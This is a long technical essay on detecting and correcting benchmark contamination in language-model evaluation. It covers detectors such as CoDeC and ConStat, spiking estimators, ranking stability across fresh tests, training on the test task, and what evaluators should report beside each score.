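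Zhang and colleagues then applied PaCoST to popular open models and suspected contamination in almost every model and benchmark. But a p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect. With 1,000 questions and a standard deviation of 0.2, an average difference in confidence of 0.011 is significant, and slightly awkward paraphrases could produce a difference that small. The controls suggest that paraphrasing didn't cause such a difference on WMDP, but they cover only that dataset.

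The effect of a leak can also survive rewording. In Singh's LeakScale experiment, exposure to the hidden facts raised Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on database tasks by 10.7 points in the original wording and 10.3 points in a paraphrase. Comparing accuracy on the two wordings would have revealed almost none of this gain. (PaCoST compares confidence, which might have behaved differently.)

### Familiarity with the question

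A model can be highly confident in an answer because it worked the answer out, not only because it memorized it. For example, many models will continue the sequence 17817817817817817 with an 8, although they have probably never seen that question. *LogProber* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) therefore measures how familiar the question is to the model, since a model can hardly work out the exact wording of a question it has never read.

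LogProber keeps a running total of the negative log-probabilities that a model assigns to the successive tokens of a question. If the model has memorized the text, the total soon stops growing. The method condenses the shape of this curve into a score, and a score below 1 suggests contamination. For Llama 1 7B, classic puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test averaged −0.40, while newly written equivalents averaged 2.64. Fine-tuning the model on the new puzzles and their answers lowered the new puzzles' average to −0.83.

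Two further experiments showed where LogProber fails. Yax and colleagues first trained the model to predict only the answers, which raised its accuracy, but LogProber didn't detect the contamination. When they trained the model to predict only the questions, LogProber flagged contamination even though accuracy didn't improve. Instruction tuning commonly trains a model on the answers alone, so LogProber would miss many leaks at that stage. Both experiments used only a handful of puzzles.

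### Examples from the same test

CoDeC, the method in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, tests whether a model becomes more confident about a dataset item after seeing another item from the same dataset. The evaluator measures the average log-probability that the model assigns to the item's tokens, first alone and then with the other item before it. The added item should raise confidence by revealing the dataset's format and vocabulary, unless the model has already memorized the dataset.

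contamination score = items on which the example lowered confidence / all items

The CoDeC paper treats scores above 80% as a warning. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but very diverse ones can reach 60%, so the paper recommends comparing several models on the same dataset. About 100 items are enough for a stable score. In the paper's main test, CoDeC ranked a dataset from the training corpus above an unseen one 99.9% of the time, while simpler methods based on token probabilities did so 76% to 90% of the time.

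CoDeC also reacts to data related to the training data. Fine-tuning a model on some MMLU questions produced high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it had not seen. This makes the method harder to evade by rewording the test, but a high score isn't proof that any particular item leaked.

### A score compared with its expected value

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) estimates how many points a leak added, which PaCoST, LogProber and CoDeC do not. It does so by defining contamination as inflated performance that fails to generalize, which covers both leaks and other kinds of overfitting.

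ConStat needs a reference test, which measures the same ability as the original test, and a set of reference models. It ranks the reference models' scores on each test, pairs scores of equal rank, and fits a smooth curve through the pairs. The curve converts a score on the reference test into an expected score on the original. In one illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference test, which gives an expected score of 37% on the original, but the model scores 72%. The estimated effect is therefore 72 − 37 = 35 points. Subtracting the two test scores would give only 12 points, an underestimate because the reference test is easier. Resampling the questions and the reference models shows how much the estimate could vary by chance.

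The reference test can consist of reworded questions, newly generated ones or a different benchmark. In a controlled experiment, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned models on half of a benchmark and measured the true effect of contamination as the gap in scores between the two halves. With newly generated questions as the reference, ConStat flagged 98% of the 61 contaminated models, and its estimates correlated closely with the measured gaps (r² = 0.94). Among released models, it estimated an inflation of 8.3 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, with a lower bound of 4.5. Mistral models also scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, which is consistent with this estimate.

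Estimates of inflation depend heavily on the choice of reference test. Phi-2's apparent inflation on GSM8K was 36 points when the reference was MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the format was responsible, since models could write out their reasoning on GSM8K but had to answer immediately on MathQA. New questions in the original style avoid this problem, but they would not reveal contamination like that in the MuSR experiment, where training on half the test raised accuracy just as much on the other half.

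ConStat also measures inflation only relative to the reference models. If the tested model and the reference models had all gained ten points from the same leak, ConStat would detect no inflation. Dekoninck and colleagues reply, correctly, that relative scores are enough for choosing between models, but a user who wants to know how often a model is right needs the absolute score.

### When detectors fail

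Contamination detection methods rely on assumptions about how models treat text they have seen. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) reviewed 50 papers in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, identified eight such assumptions and concluded that six can fail. They tested three of the eight, including the assumption that a model assigns higher probability to text it has seen. Detectors based on these three barely beat guessing on pretraining data, but on one fine-tuning dataset the best detector ranked a seen text above an unseen one 99.4% of the time.

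Detectors can also score well by picking up differences between seen and unseen texts other than whether the model was trained on them. When Fu and colleagues took the seen and unseen texts from different fields, the results depended mainly on which field's text was easier to predict. CoDeC's near-perfect result has a similar weakness, because the seen datasets were parts of training corpora while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks and news.

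*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) removed that difference by giving CoDeC the training and test portions of the same four corpora. CoDeC flagged both portions every time, for all four sizes of Pythia model. The study also tested two forms of dataset inference, which combines many weak signs of familiarity and compares a suspect dataset with an unseen one. Across 25 models, the three methods were correct in 201 of 335 verdicts.

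Ordinary dataset inference did best. It got 28 of 32 verdicts right on the Pythia models, where the evaluator had unseen text from the same source. On the newer OLMo 2 models, it flagged the training portions of MMLU and DROP, a reading test, apparently in error. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest it was detecting differences between the portions of each benchmark. Some of the flags might have been correct if copies of the questions had reached the model through web pages. The second form of dataset inference generates its own unseen text for comparison. It got only 12 of 32 verdicts right with 2,000 texts, about the size of a benchmark, compared with 23 when its text generator had far more data to learn from.

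Other weaknesses depend on the form of the leak. Braun notes that asking a model to recite a dataset tests whether it saw the whole file, so it misses items that leaked individually or as paraphrases. *DVD* (2026) reports that common detectors are also unreliable on reworded variants. Tests based only on a model's answers have known problems with question difficulty and sensitivity to the prompt, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds differences between model families as another.

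Failing to detect contamination is therefore weak evidence that a test set is uncontaminated. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that probing a closed model cannot verify that its training data doesn't overlap with the test set, so the accurate entry in a contamination report is often "unknown".

### Spiking the training data

Wei and colleagues propose spiking, in which developers deliberately contaminate their models with a few test items. They insert randomly chosen items into the training data at known rates and hold others back. After training, they compare the model's behavior on the two groups and use the difference to calibrate a memorization predictor, which estimates the probability that any other item leaked. A correctness predictor estimates the probability that the model would have answered an item correctly without a leak.

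Write y for the observed result on an item (1 if correct, 0 if not), m for the predicted probability that it leaked, and c for the predicted probability of a correct answer without a leak. The four estimators are

naive = average of y

weighting = sum of (1 − m) × y / sum of (1 − m)

imputation = average of c

combined = average of [m × c + (1 − m) × y]

The naive estimator is the ordinary score. Weighting gives less weight to items that probably leaked, while imputation uses none of the observed results. The combined estimator replaces a result only to the extent that the item appears to have leaked.

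Suppose the 300 leaked questions in the running example are hard ones, and the model would have solved 30% of them without the leak. It solves 60% of the other 700. The clean score is (90 + 420)/1,000 = 51%, while the naive score is still 72%. Even with perfect detection, dropping the leaked questions gives 60%, which removes only 12 of the 21 points of inflation because the hard questions are now missing. If the correctness predictor correctly assigns 30% to the leaked questions and 60% to the others, imputation and the combined estimator both recover 51%.

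If detection is imperfect, some of contamination's effect remains in the score. If m is 0.8 for every leaked question and 0.1 for every other question, weighting gives (60 + 378)/(60 + 630) = 63.5%. The combined estimator with a perfect correctness predictor gives 55.2%. If the correctness predictor doesn't account for the leaked questions being hard and gives every question a 60% chance of a correct answer, imputation gives 60%, no better than dropping the leaked questions.

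### How well correction works in simulation

Wei and colleagues tested the estimators on the pair of larger Hubble models, using their simulated tests of 500 items with 30% leaked. They reserved about 4,000 other items per benchmark for calibration. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times and compared the estimates with the clean model's accuracy on the same test items.

The memorization predictors used the probabilities that the model assigned to an item's tokens. On MMLU, the best one ranked a leaked item above an unseen one 56% of the time when the training data contained one copy of it, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 79% with 16 copies and essentially 100% with 64 or 256. For single copies, even a predictor that compared the contaminated model with its uncontaminated counterpart reached only 53%, so the lack of a clean reference model doesn't fully explain the weak result.

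For the correctness predictor, Wei and colleagues used the confidence of another model, Qwen3 8B, in the right answer. This table shows the typical error on MMLU, in points. In the last two columns, the leaked items had 64 or 256 copies.

| Estimator | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Only easy items leaked | Only hard items leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
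| Weighting | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Imputation | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

For random leaks with many copies, the combined estimator cut the error from 13.1 points to 1.8. With one copy, correction hardly helped, but there was little error to correct. But when only easy items had leaked, the ordinary score was nearly right and the combined estimator added an error of 11 points. When only hard items had leaked, it removed about half of the error. An evaluator can't tell from the score which case applies, so knowing which items are likely to leak would be very useful.

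Weighting still had an error of 6.4 points after heavy random leaks, although the predictor ranked leaked items almost perfectly. Chance differences between the 350 unseen items and the full 500 would account for only about 1.5 points of that error. The rest probably came from some leaked items keeping too much weight, because weighting requires accurate probabilities as well as a correct ranking.

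Calibrating the memorization predictor means fitting a curve with only two parameters, and about 10 spiked items were enough for heavy leaks. The correctness predictor needed several hundred. A developer might not have to spike each benchmark, because a predictor calibrated on Wikipedia passages cut the weighting estimator's error on heavily leaked MMLU items from 13.1 points to 5.5. At 16 copies, however, the estimator's error with the same predictor was 6.9 points, slightly worse than with no correction.

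Wei and colleagues also applied the ConTAM study's threshold rule, which doesn't need spiking, to their memorization scores. The rule typically marked about 60% of the items as leaked when the true share was 30%. With single copies on MMLU, it increased the error from 1.8 points to 7.4. This supports the earlier concern that choosing the threshold with the strongest apparent effect exaggerates contamination.

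The simulation leaves out some difficulties of real leaks. All leaked items were exact copies, which are the easiest to recognize from token probabilities. The results on unseen items came from the clean model, so a leak couldn't affect them. The estimators would not remove a spillover like the one on MuSR. Qwen3 8B may also have seen MMLU, in which case its confidence partly reflects memorization rather than the difficulty of the questions.

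### Rewriting the test

An evaluator who can't correct a score may try to rewrite the benchmark so that memorized answers no longer help. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 ways of doing this, from adding typos to having a language model write new questions, on ten models and five benchmarks. They first checked the models for contamination with three detectors, then fine-tuned them on the original benchmarks, either for one pass mixed with 20,000 other examples or for three passes with nothing else.

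They measured two properties:

fidelity = share of questions on which a clean model's result is the same before and after rewriting

resistance = share of rewritten questions on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result

This table shows some of the MMLU results, with resistance measured after the lighter contamination. MPA is a combined strategy that rewords questions and options, adds context and an extra wrong option, and changes the order.

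| Strategy | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Synonyms | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| MPA | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| New questions that require analysis | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Small edits preserved the test but gave almost no protection. None of the 16 strategies meant to keep a question's meaning was significantly more resistant to contamination than the original test on all five benchmarks. Generating questions with a different meaning did much better on the two benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried it, but fidelity to the original test was low. Some rewrites were also faulty. For example, MPA turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States but kept the original answer, that it depends on the country.

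A carefully matched new test such as GSM1k could have low fidelity and still measure the same ability, because fidelity compares results question by question. If a model solves 70% of the questions in each of two unrelated, equally hard sets, its results on randomly paired questions will agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence against light rewording than against writing new questions.

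Another approach keeps the questions and changes how the model processes them. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Zhe and Sakuma (2026) slightly alter the model's internal representation of the input, using a less contaminated reference model as a guide. They report that this suppresses much of the memorized behaviour with little loss of performance on clean inputs. The evaluator needs access to the model's internals and has to find a suitable reference model.

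### Correcting the other metrics

The spiking estimators are designed for accuracy, and Wei and colleagues didn't test them on calibration, fairness or robustness. The formulas for those metrics show what extending the estimators to them would require.

Correcting ECE requires estimates of both the model's accuracy and its confidence without the leak. In the running example, the overconfident model had an ECE of 0.20 without the leak and 0.14 with it. If an evaluator corrects accuracy on the leaked items from 100% to 60% but leaves confidence at 1.0, the result is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.26, which is above the true value of 0.20. A developer could estimate the model's confidence without the leak by comparing its average confidence on spiked and held-back items. Dropping leaked items also works if they leaked at random, although the smaller test makes ECE noisier.

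Equalized odds requires the evaluator to correct four rates, one for each combination of group and true label. If the memorization predictor needed 10 spiked items for each, 40 would be enough, but separate correctness predictors could need more than 1,000. A single predictor for all groups would need fewer spiked items but could create a false gap between groups. If text about one group is generally more predictable, the predictor may misclassify that group's easiest items as leaked and discount them, which would make the model look worse for that group.

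Performance drop rate (PDR) is easier to correct than attack success rate (ASR). PDR depends on two average scores, so an evaluator can correct the scores before and after the attack separately. In the case where rewording breaks recall, only the score before the attack needs correcting, from 72% to 60%, and the PDR becomes 1 − 45/60 = 25%. ASR also depends on which individual answers changed. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly before an attack and 450 after it, ASR could be anywhere from 25% to 92%, depending on how many wrong answers the attack turned right. To correct ASR, the correctness predictor would have to estimate the results before and after the attack jointly for each question.

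On safety tests, another model's refusals are a poor guide to what this model would have refused without the leak, because they partly reflect the other developer's policy. Spiking the training data could also change the behaviour that the test measures. If a developer inserts harmful requests paired with refusals, the model may learn to refuse similar requests, including the ones the developer held back for comparison.

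## What is the case for trusting these metrics, and the case against?

Automatic metrics usually rank a strong model above a weak one, even on a test that has partly leaked. They are much less reliable for ranking models that score within a point or two of each other, and a score on a leaked test poorly predicts how often a model will answer new questions correctly.

### Cost, repeatability and openness

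Automated metrics make it practical to compare many models on many tasks. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), tested 30 models on 42 scenarios, which are tasks paired with particular data. This took 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of GPU time for open ones. Human graders could hardly have covered so much. When the researchers needed people to judge machine-written disinformation, time and cost limited them to six models. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the 16 core scenarios, and some prominent models had none in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0% and tested every model under the same conditions.

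The results were also fairly repeatable. Liang and colleagues ran each test three times with different worked examples in the prompt, and for 24 of 28 models the best and worst runs typically differed by less than 3 points. The choice of method mattered far more, so evaluators using different methods could each get repeatable results and still disagree about which model was better. On OpenBookQA, the open model OPT scored 58.6% and an Anthropic model 55.8% when the evaluator scored each answer option separately and adjusted for how probable the option was on its own. When the prompt listed all the options together, OPT scored 30.9% and the Anthropic model 69.6%.

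HELM published every prompt and response, so anyone can check the grading. Such checks catch errors, like the scoring bug that Schaeffer and colleagues found while running MATH. But publishing test items is also how they get into training data. Liang and colleagues admitted to a "limited understanding" of how contaminated their 30 models were. They could only flag results where a developer had disclosed possible contamination, and few had. They encouraged test authors to use canaries, unique strings placed in a test's files so developers can find and remove copies. A canary doesn't help if someone reposts a question without it.

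### Do rankings survive a fresh test?

Many readers of a leaderboard only want to know which model is better. If the same share f of a test leaked to every model, and every model recalls all of it, then

observed accuracy = f + (1 − f) × clean score

and the order stays the same. With a 30% leak, models with clean scores of 60% and 65% would score 72% and 75.5%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.5, but the better model still leads.

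The best historical support for trusting these metrics comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had been tuning their models against the original test sets for almost a decade. Accuracy on the new sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

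The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new tests, whereas they should have lost the most if tuning had inflated the old scores. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they almost exactly reproduced the old ImageNet accuracies by using only the easiest new images. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another but accuracies do not.

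This history is only partly reassuring for language models. Everyone in image recognition tuned against the same public test, whereas a leak can affect only some developers' training data. Even on ImageNet, the first-placed model dropped to third on the new test and the fourth-placed one rose to first, though only 0.4 points had separated them on the old test.

Studies of language models mostly find that changing the test questions lowers scores but largely preserves rankings. *YourBench* (2025) generated new questions in the style of seven MMLU subjects and tested eight models on them. The new questions were harder, but the models ranked in exactly the same order by average score as they did on MMLU. Agreement on individual subjects was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.38. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern for paraphrased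 questions.

MMLU-CF allows a closer look. Zhao and colleagues published scores on both the old and new tests for five commercial models and at least 15 open models with 14 billion parameters or more. These 20 models form 190 pairs, and the two tests agree on the order of 168 of them. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share that swapped, is therefore 0.77. The swaps are concentrated among close scores:

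| Gap on MMLU | Pairs | Pairs that swapped on MMLU-CF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point or less | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| More than 1 point | 172 | 13 (8%) |

For these models, a lead of a point or less on MMLU predicted the leader on MMLU-CF no better than chance. Qwen2-72B accounts for seven of the 22 swaps in rank. MMLU-CF also changed the answer options, so the swaps may not be due to contamination.

*Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, points out that two tests can rank models alike even if they measure different abilities, because strong models do well on most tests. High agreement between two rankings is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If the models range from tiny to the largest, their ranking will look stable on almost any reasonable test.

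### Unequal leaks

The argument from rankings relies on the assumption that a leak helps every model equally. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four recent base models on 20 benchmarks and found very large differences in leakage. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer. In one case, a model reproduced a HumanEval programming problem down to the misspelling "examble".

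| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | Average score | Average with no credit for leaked items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last if it gets no credit for leaked items. That is a worst case, because ERNIE would have solved some of those items anyway. It would still beat the other three models' original scores if it could have earned more than about 69% of the lost credit without the leak. This is quite possible, since those models average 78 to 80 on the same benchmarks, but the true order is unknown.

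The method can also miss leaks, since a model may have memorized items that it didn't recite. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems with stricter tests, yet only 6.1% of its items counted as leaked for ERNIE, presumably because its reference solutions differ from HumanEval's. ERNIE therefore kept most of its credit on a benchmark whose questions it had evidently seen.

Leaks can also differ between versions of one developer's model. In the same study, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned hidden grading rules while solving 9 of 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, although neither the instructions nor anything it had read during the task contained them. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one task. An automatic judge counted these cases, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't reliably avoid the problem.

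Even models exposed to the same test questions can benefit unequally, because they differ in how much they memorize and forget. Suppose the same 30% of a test leaked to the two models with clean scores of 60% and 65%. If the weaker model recalls every leaked answer, it scores 72%. If the stronger model recalls only half of them and answers the remaining questions with its usual 65% accuracy, it scores 70.3% and falls behind.

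### Margins of a point or two

A small leak can reorder models with similar scores. By the mixture formula, if 5% of the items leak and accuracy on them rises by 20 points, the overall score rises by one point. Some models' accuracy dropped by as much as 8 points when they were tested on new school mathematics problems.

Close scores are hard to interpret even when no test questions have leaked. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) describes an 899-question test and reports that differences below about 2 points (about 18 questions) are too small to distinguish from chance.

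Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, asked whether close rankings depend on which questions a benchmark includes. They looked for questions that favour one family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, over equally able models from other families. They then ranked the models again on the half of each benchmark with the least favouritism, keeping the same mix of subjects and difficulty. For comparison, they also ranked them on random halves with the same mix.

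| Benchmark | Close pairs that swapped, least favouritism | Close pairs that swapped, random half |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The table covers pairs of models from different families that score within one point of each other. The overall rankings barely moved, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90 to 0.95. A leak in one developer's data would make some questions favour its models, but so would any other difference in training data. The experiment therefore doesn't measure contamination, but it does show that a lead of less than a point often depends on the choice of questions.

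Rankings on safety tests are even less stable. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four benchmarks, some of which use attack success rate. Agreement among the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average of 0.25 for random rankings. Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks cover different kinds of risk and most of the results rest on 50 cases per model. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared 13 models and found that rankings shifted most in the middle, where one finance model moved across nine positions depending on the evaluation. The defence that rankings remain stable therefore applies mainly to accuracy.

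### Several metrics on the same questions

HELM argued mainly that evaluators should report several metrics for the same task. It measured accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency, and covered 98 of the 112 possible combinations of metric and core scenario. Using several metrics can reveal weaknesses that accuracy alone doesn't show. On NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia had the third-highest accuracy, at 72.6%. Its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the text had small alterations, such as typos.

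A model that recalls answers only when it sees the exact wording would show the same kind of drop, so reporting robustness beside accuracy can expose it. (HELM's result isn't evidence of a leak, since ordinary sensitivity to typos could also explain it.)

If the model still recognizes the altered questions, all four metrics can improve together. In the earlier examples, the 30% leak that raises accuracy can also lower ECE, the equalized odds difference and attack success rate. A reader might treat these improvements as independent confirmation of each other, although they all come from the same leak.

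In HELM's results, accuracy, robustness and fairness were very strongly correlated in every scenario. Liang and colleagues attribute this partly to how they defined robustness and fairness, both of which they measured as worst-case accuracy on altered versions of the same questions. They used alterations such as typos to test robustness and changes such as a different dialect to test fairness. Any item that a model recalls in every version raises all three scores.

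Calibration was less consistently tied to accuracy. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, with correlations above 0.8 in both cases. Calibration therefore adds information that accuracy doesn't, but a reader can't tell whether a test has leaked from whether calibration improves or worsens. Confirming a result independently requires different questions as well as different metrics.

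### Training on the test task

A model can also gain an advantage without seeing any test items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean preparing a model for a type of test, such as by adding multiple-choice questions to its pretraining data. They regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons misleading when some models have had more of this training than others.

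They compared 56 base models trained before or after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices. To allow for differences in computation, they fitted

accuracy = chance accuracy + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here C is the computation spent on pretraining, c is the point where accuracy starts to rise above guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the newer models' advantage at equal computation. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data and fitted the formula again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems.

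| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC-Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

None of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the advantage artificially by fine-tuning a group of older models, which then led the same models without fine-tuning by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When they then fine-tuned both groups, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test.

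Leaked items are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Evaluators normally run ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag without listing the options, and take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. In that format, newer and older models differed by about a point at most. The large gaps appeared only when the researchers listed the options, as MMLU does. A model that had memorized the answers should have had some advantage in the usual format too.

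Giving all the models the same fine-tuning also changed how different developers' models compared. Before it, Qwen 1.5 had looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models had scored no better than guessing. Afterwards, the relationship between computation and score was similar in all three families.

The adjustment is also relevant to emergent abilities, which seem absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Before fine-tuning, older models needed about 1.3 × 10²² pretraining operations to beat guessing on MMLU. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, they needed 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times fewer. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation explained 63% of the variation before fine-tuning and 95% after. Much of the apparent jump therefore probably came from models learning to handle the multiple-choice format.

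*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Without fine-tuning, Kendall's tau between model rankings on two benchmarks averaged only 0.52, and even the two mathematics tests reached 0.55. Fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's training set raised the average to 0.76 and the mathematics figure to 0.84. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest models tested had 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for leading models.

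Equal practice may not remove the advantage of a model trained on the test, because fine-tuning on other questions doesn't necessarily erase memorized answers. The method also requires access to the model's weights. It measures what a model could do after further training, so someone who will use the model as released still needs the ordinary score.

The choice of practice data also affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that one small Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset used for fine-tuning. They instead train each model with reinforcement learning, first on one question with its answer and then on the benchmark's own questions without answers. In the second stage, the model is rewarded when its answer matches the one it gives most often. Before this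 training, models fine-tuned for reasoning from Qwen2.5-Math-7B outscored the original by an average of 27 points. That lead almost vanished when every model received the training.

Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported progress came from familiarity with the task. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the truncated MATH-500 problems in Wu and colleagues' test, so rewarding the model's most frequent answers may have brought out memorized ones. Wang and Heckel got nearly the same results when they trained on half of the benchmark and tested on the other half, but this doesn't rule out recall if both halves had leaked earlier. They saw a similar pattern in Llama models, which makes recall less likely to be the whole explanation. Some models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead, so not all of the progress came from familiarity.

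### What to report beside each score

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) asks developers to disclose this overlap because only they can check it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also calls for scores adjusted for contamination.

| Family | What to report beside the usual score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Separate scores for leaked and unseen items, the number of each, and a score on new questions of matched difficulty |
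| Calibration | ECE on questions written after the end of all training, with average confidence and accuracy |
| Fairness | Leak rates for each group and true label, with true and false positive rates on unseen items |
| Robustness | Accuracy before and after the attack, the number of answers that changed in each direction, and whether the altered versions were public |

In the running example, a report would give 72% overall, 100% on 300 leaked questions and 60% on 700 unseen ones, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points on the last figure. A reader could see that 72% overstates accuracy on new questions. The matched test accounts for differences in difficulty between the two groups.

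The set of new questions used to measure calibration should be large, because chance inflates expected calibration error (ECE) on small sets. Reporting average confidence alongside accuracy also shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall.

An overall leak rate isn't enough to judge how contamination affects a fairness metric. If two groups have the same number of test items, a 30% leak could mean that 30% of each group's items leaked, or 60% of one group's and none of the other's. The first makes the model look fairer than it is, while the second can make it look less fair. Fairness tests should report leak rates by group, as Reddy M and Karmakar did by subject area for MMLU, where rates ranged from 10.3% in the humanities to 18.1% in science and mathematics.

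Safety tests need to report refusal rates on published prompts, on new prompts in the same style, and on harmless requests. If a language model grades the responses, the report should name it and disclose whether the tested model was trained on its output, because that can bias the grader in the tested model's favor (preference leakage).

Reports of accuracy, calibration, fairness and robustness also need to state the exact prompt format and the rule for deciding that a test item leaked. When one model leads another by less than a point, Zheng and Yang ask for evidence that the ranking holds when the mix of questions changes. Without that evidence, a leaderboard should list the models as tied.
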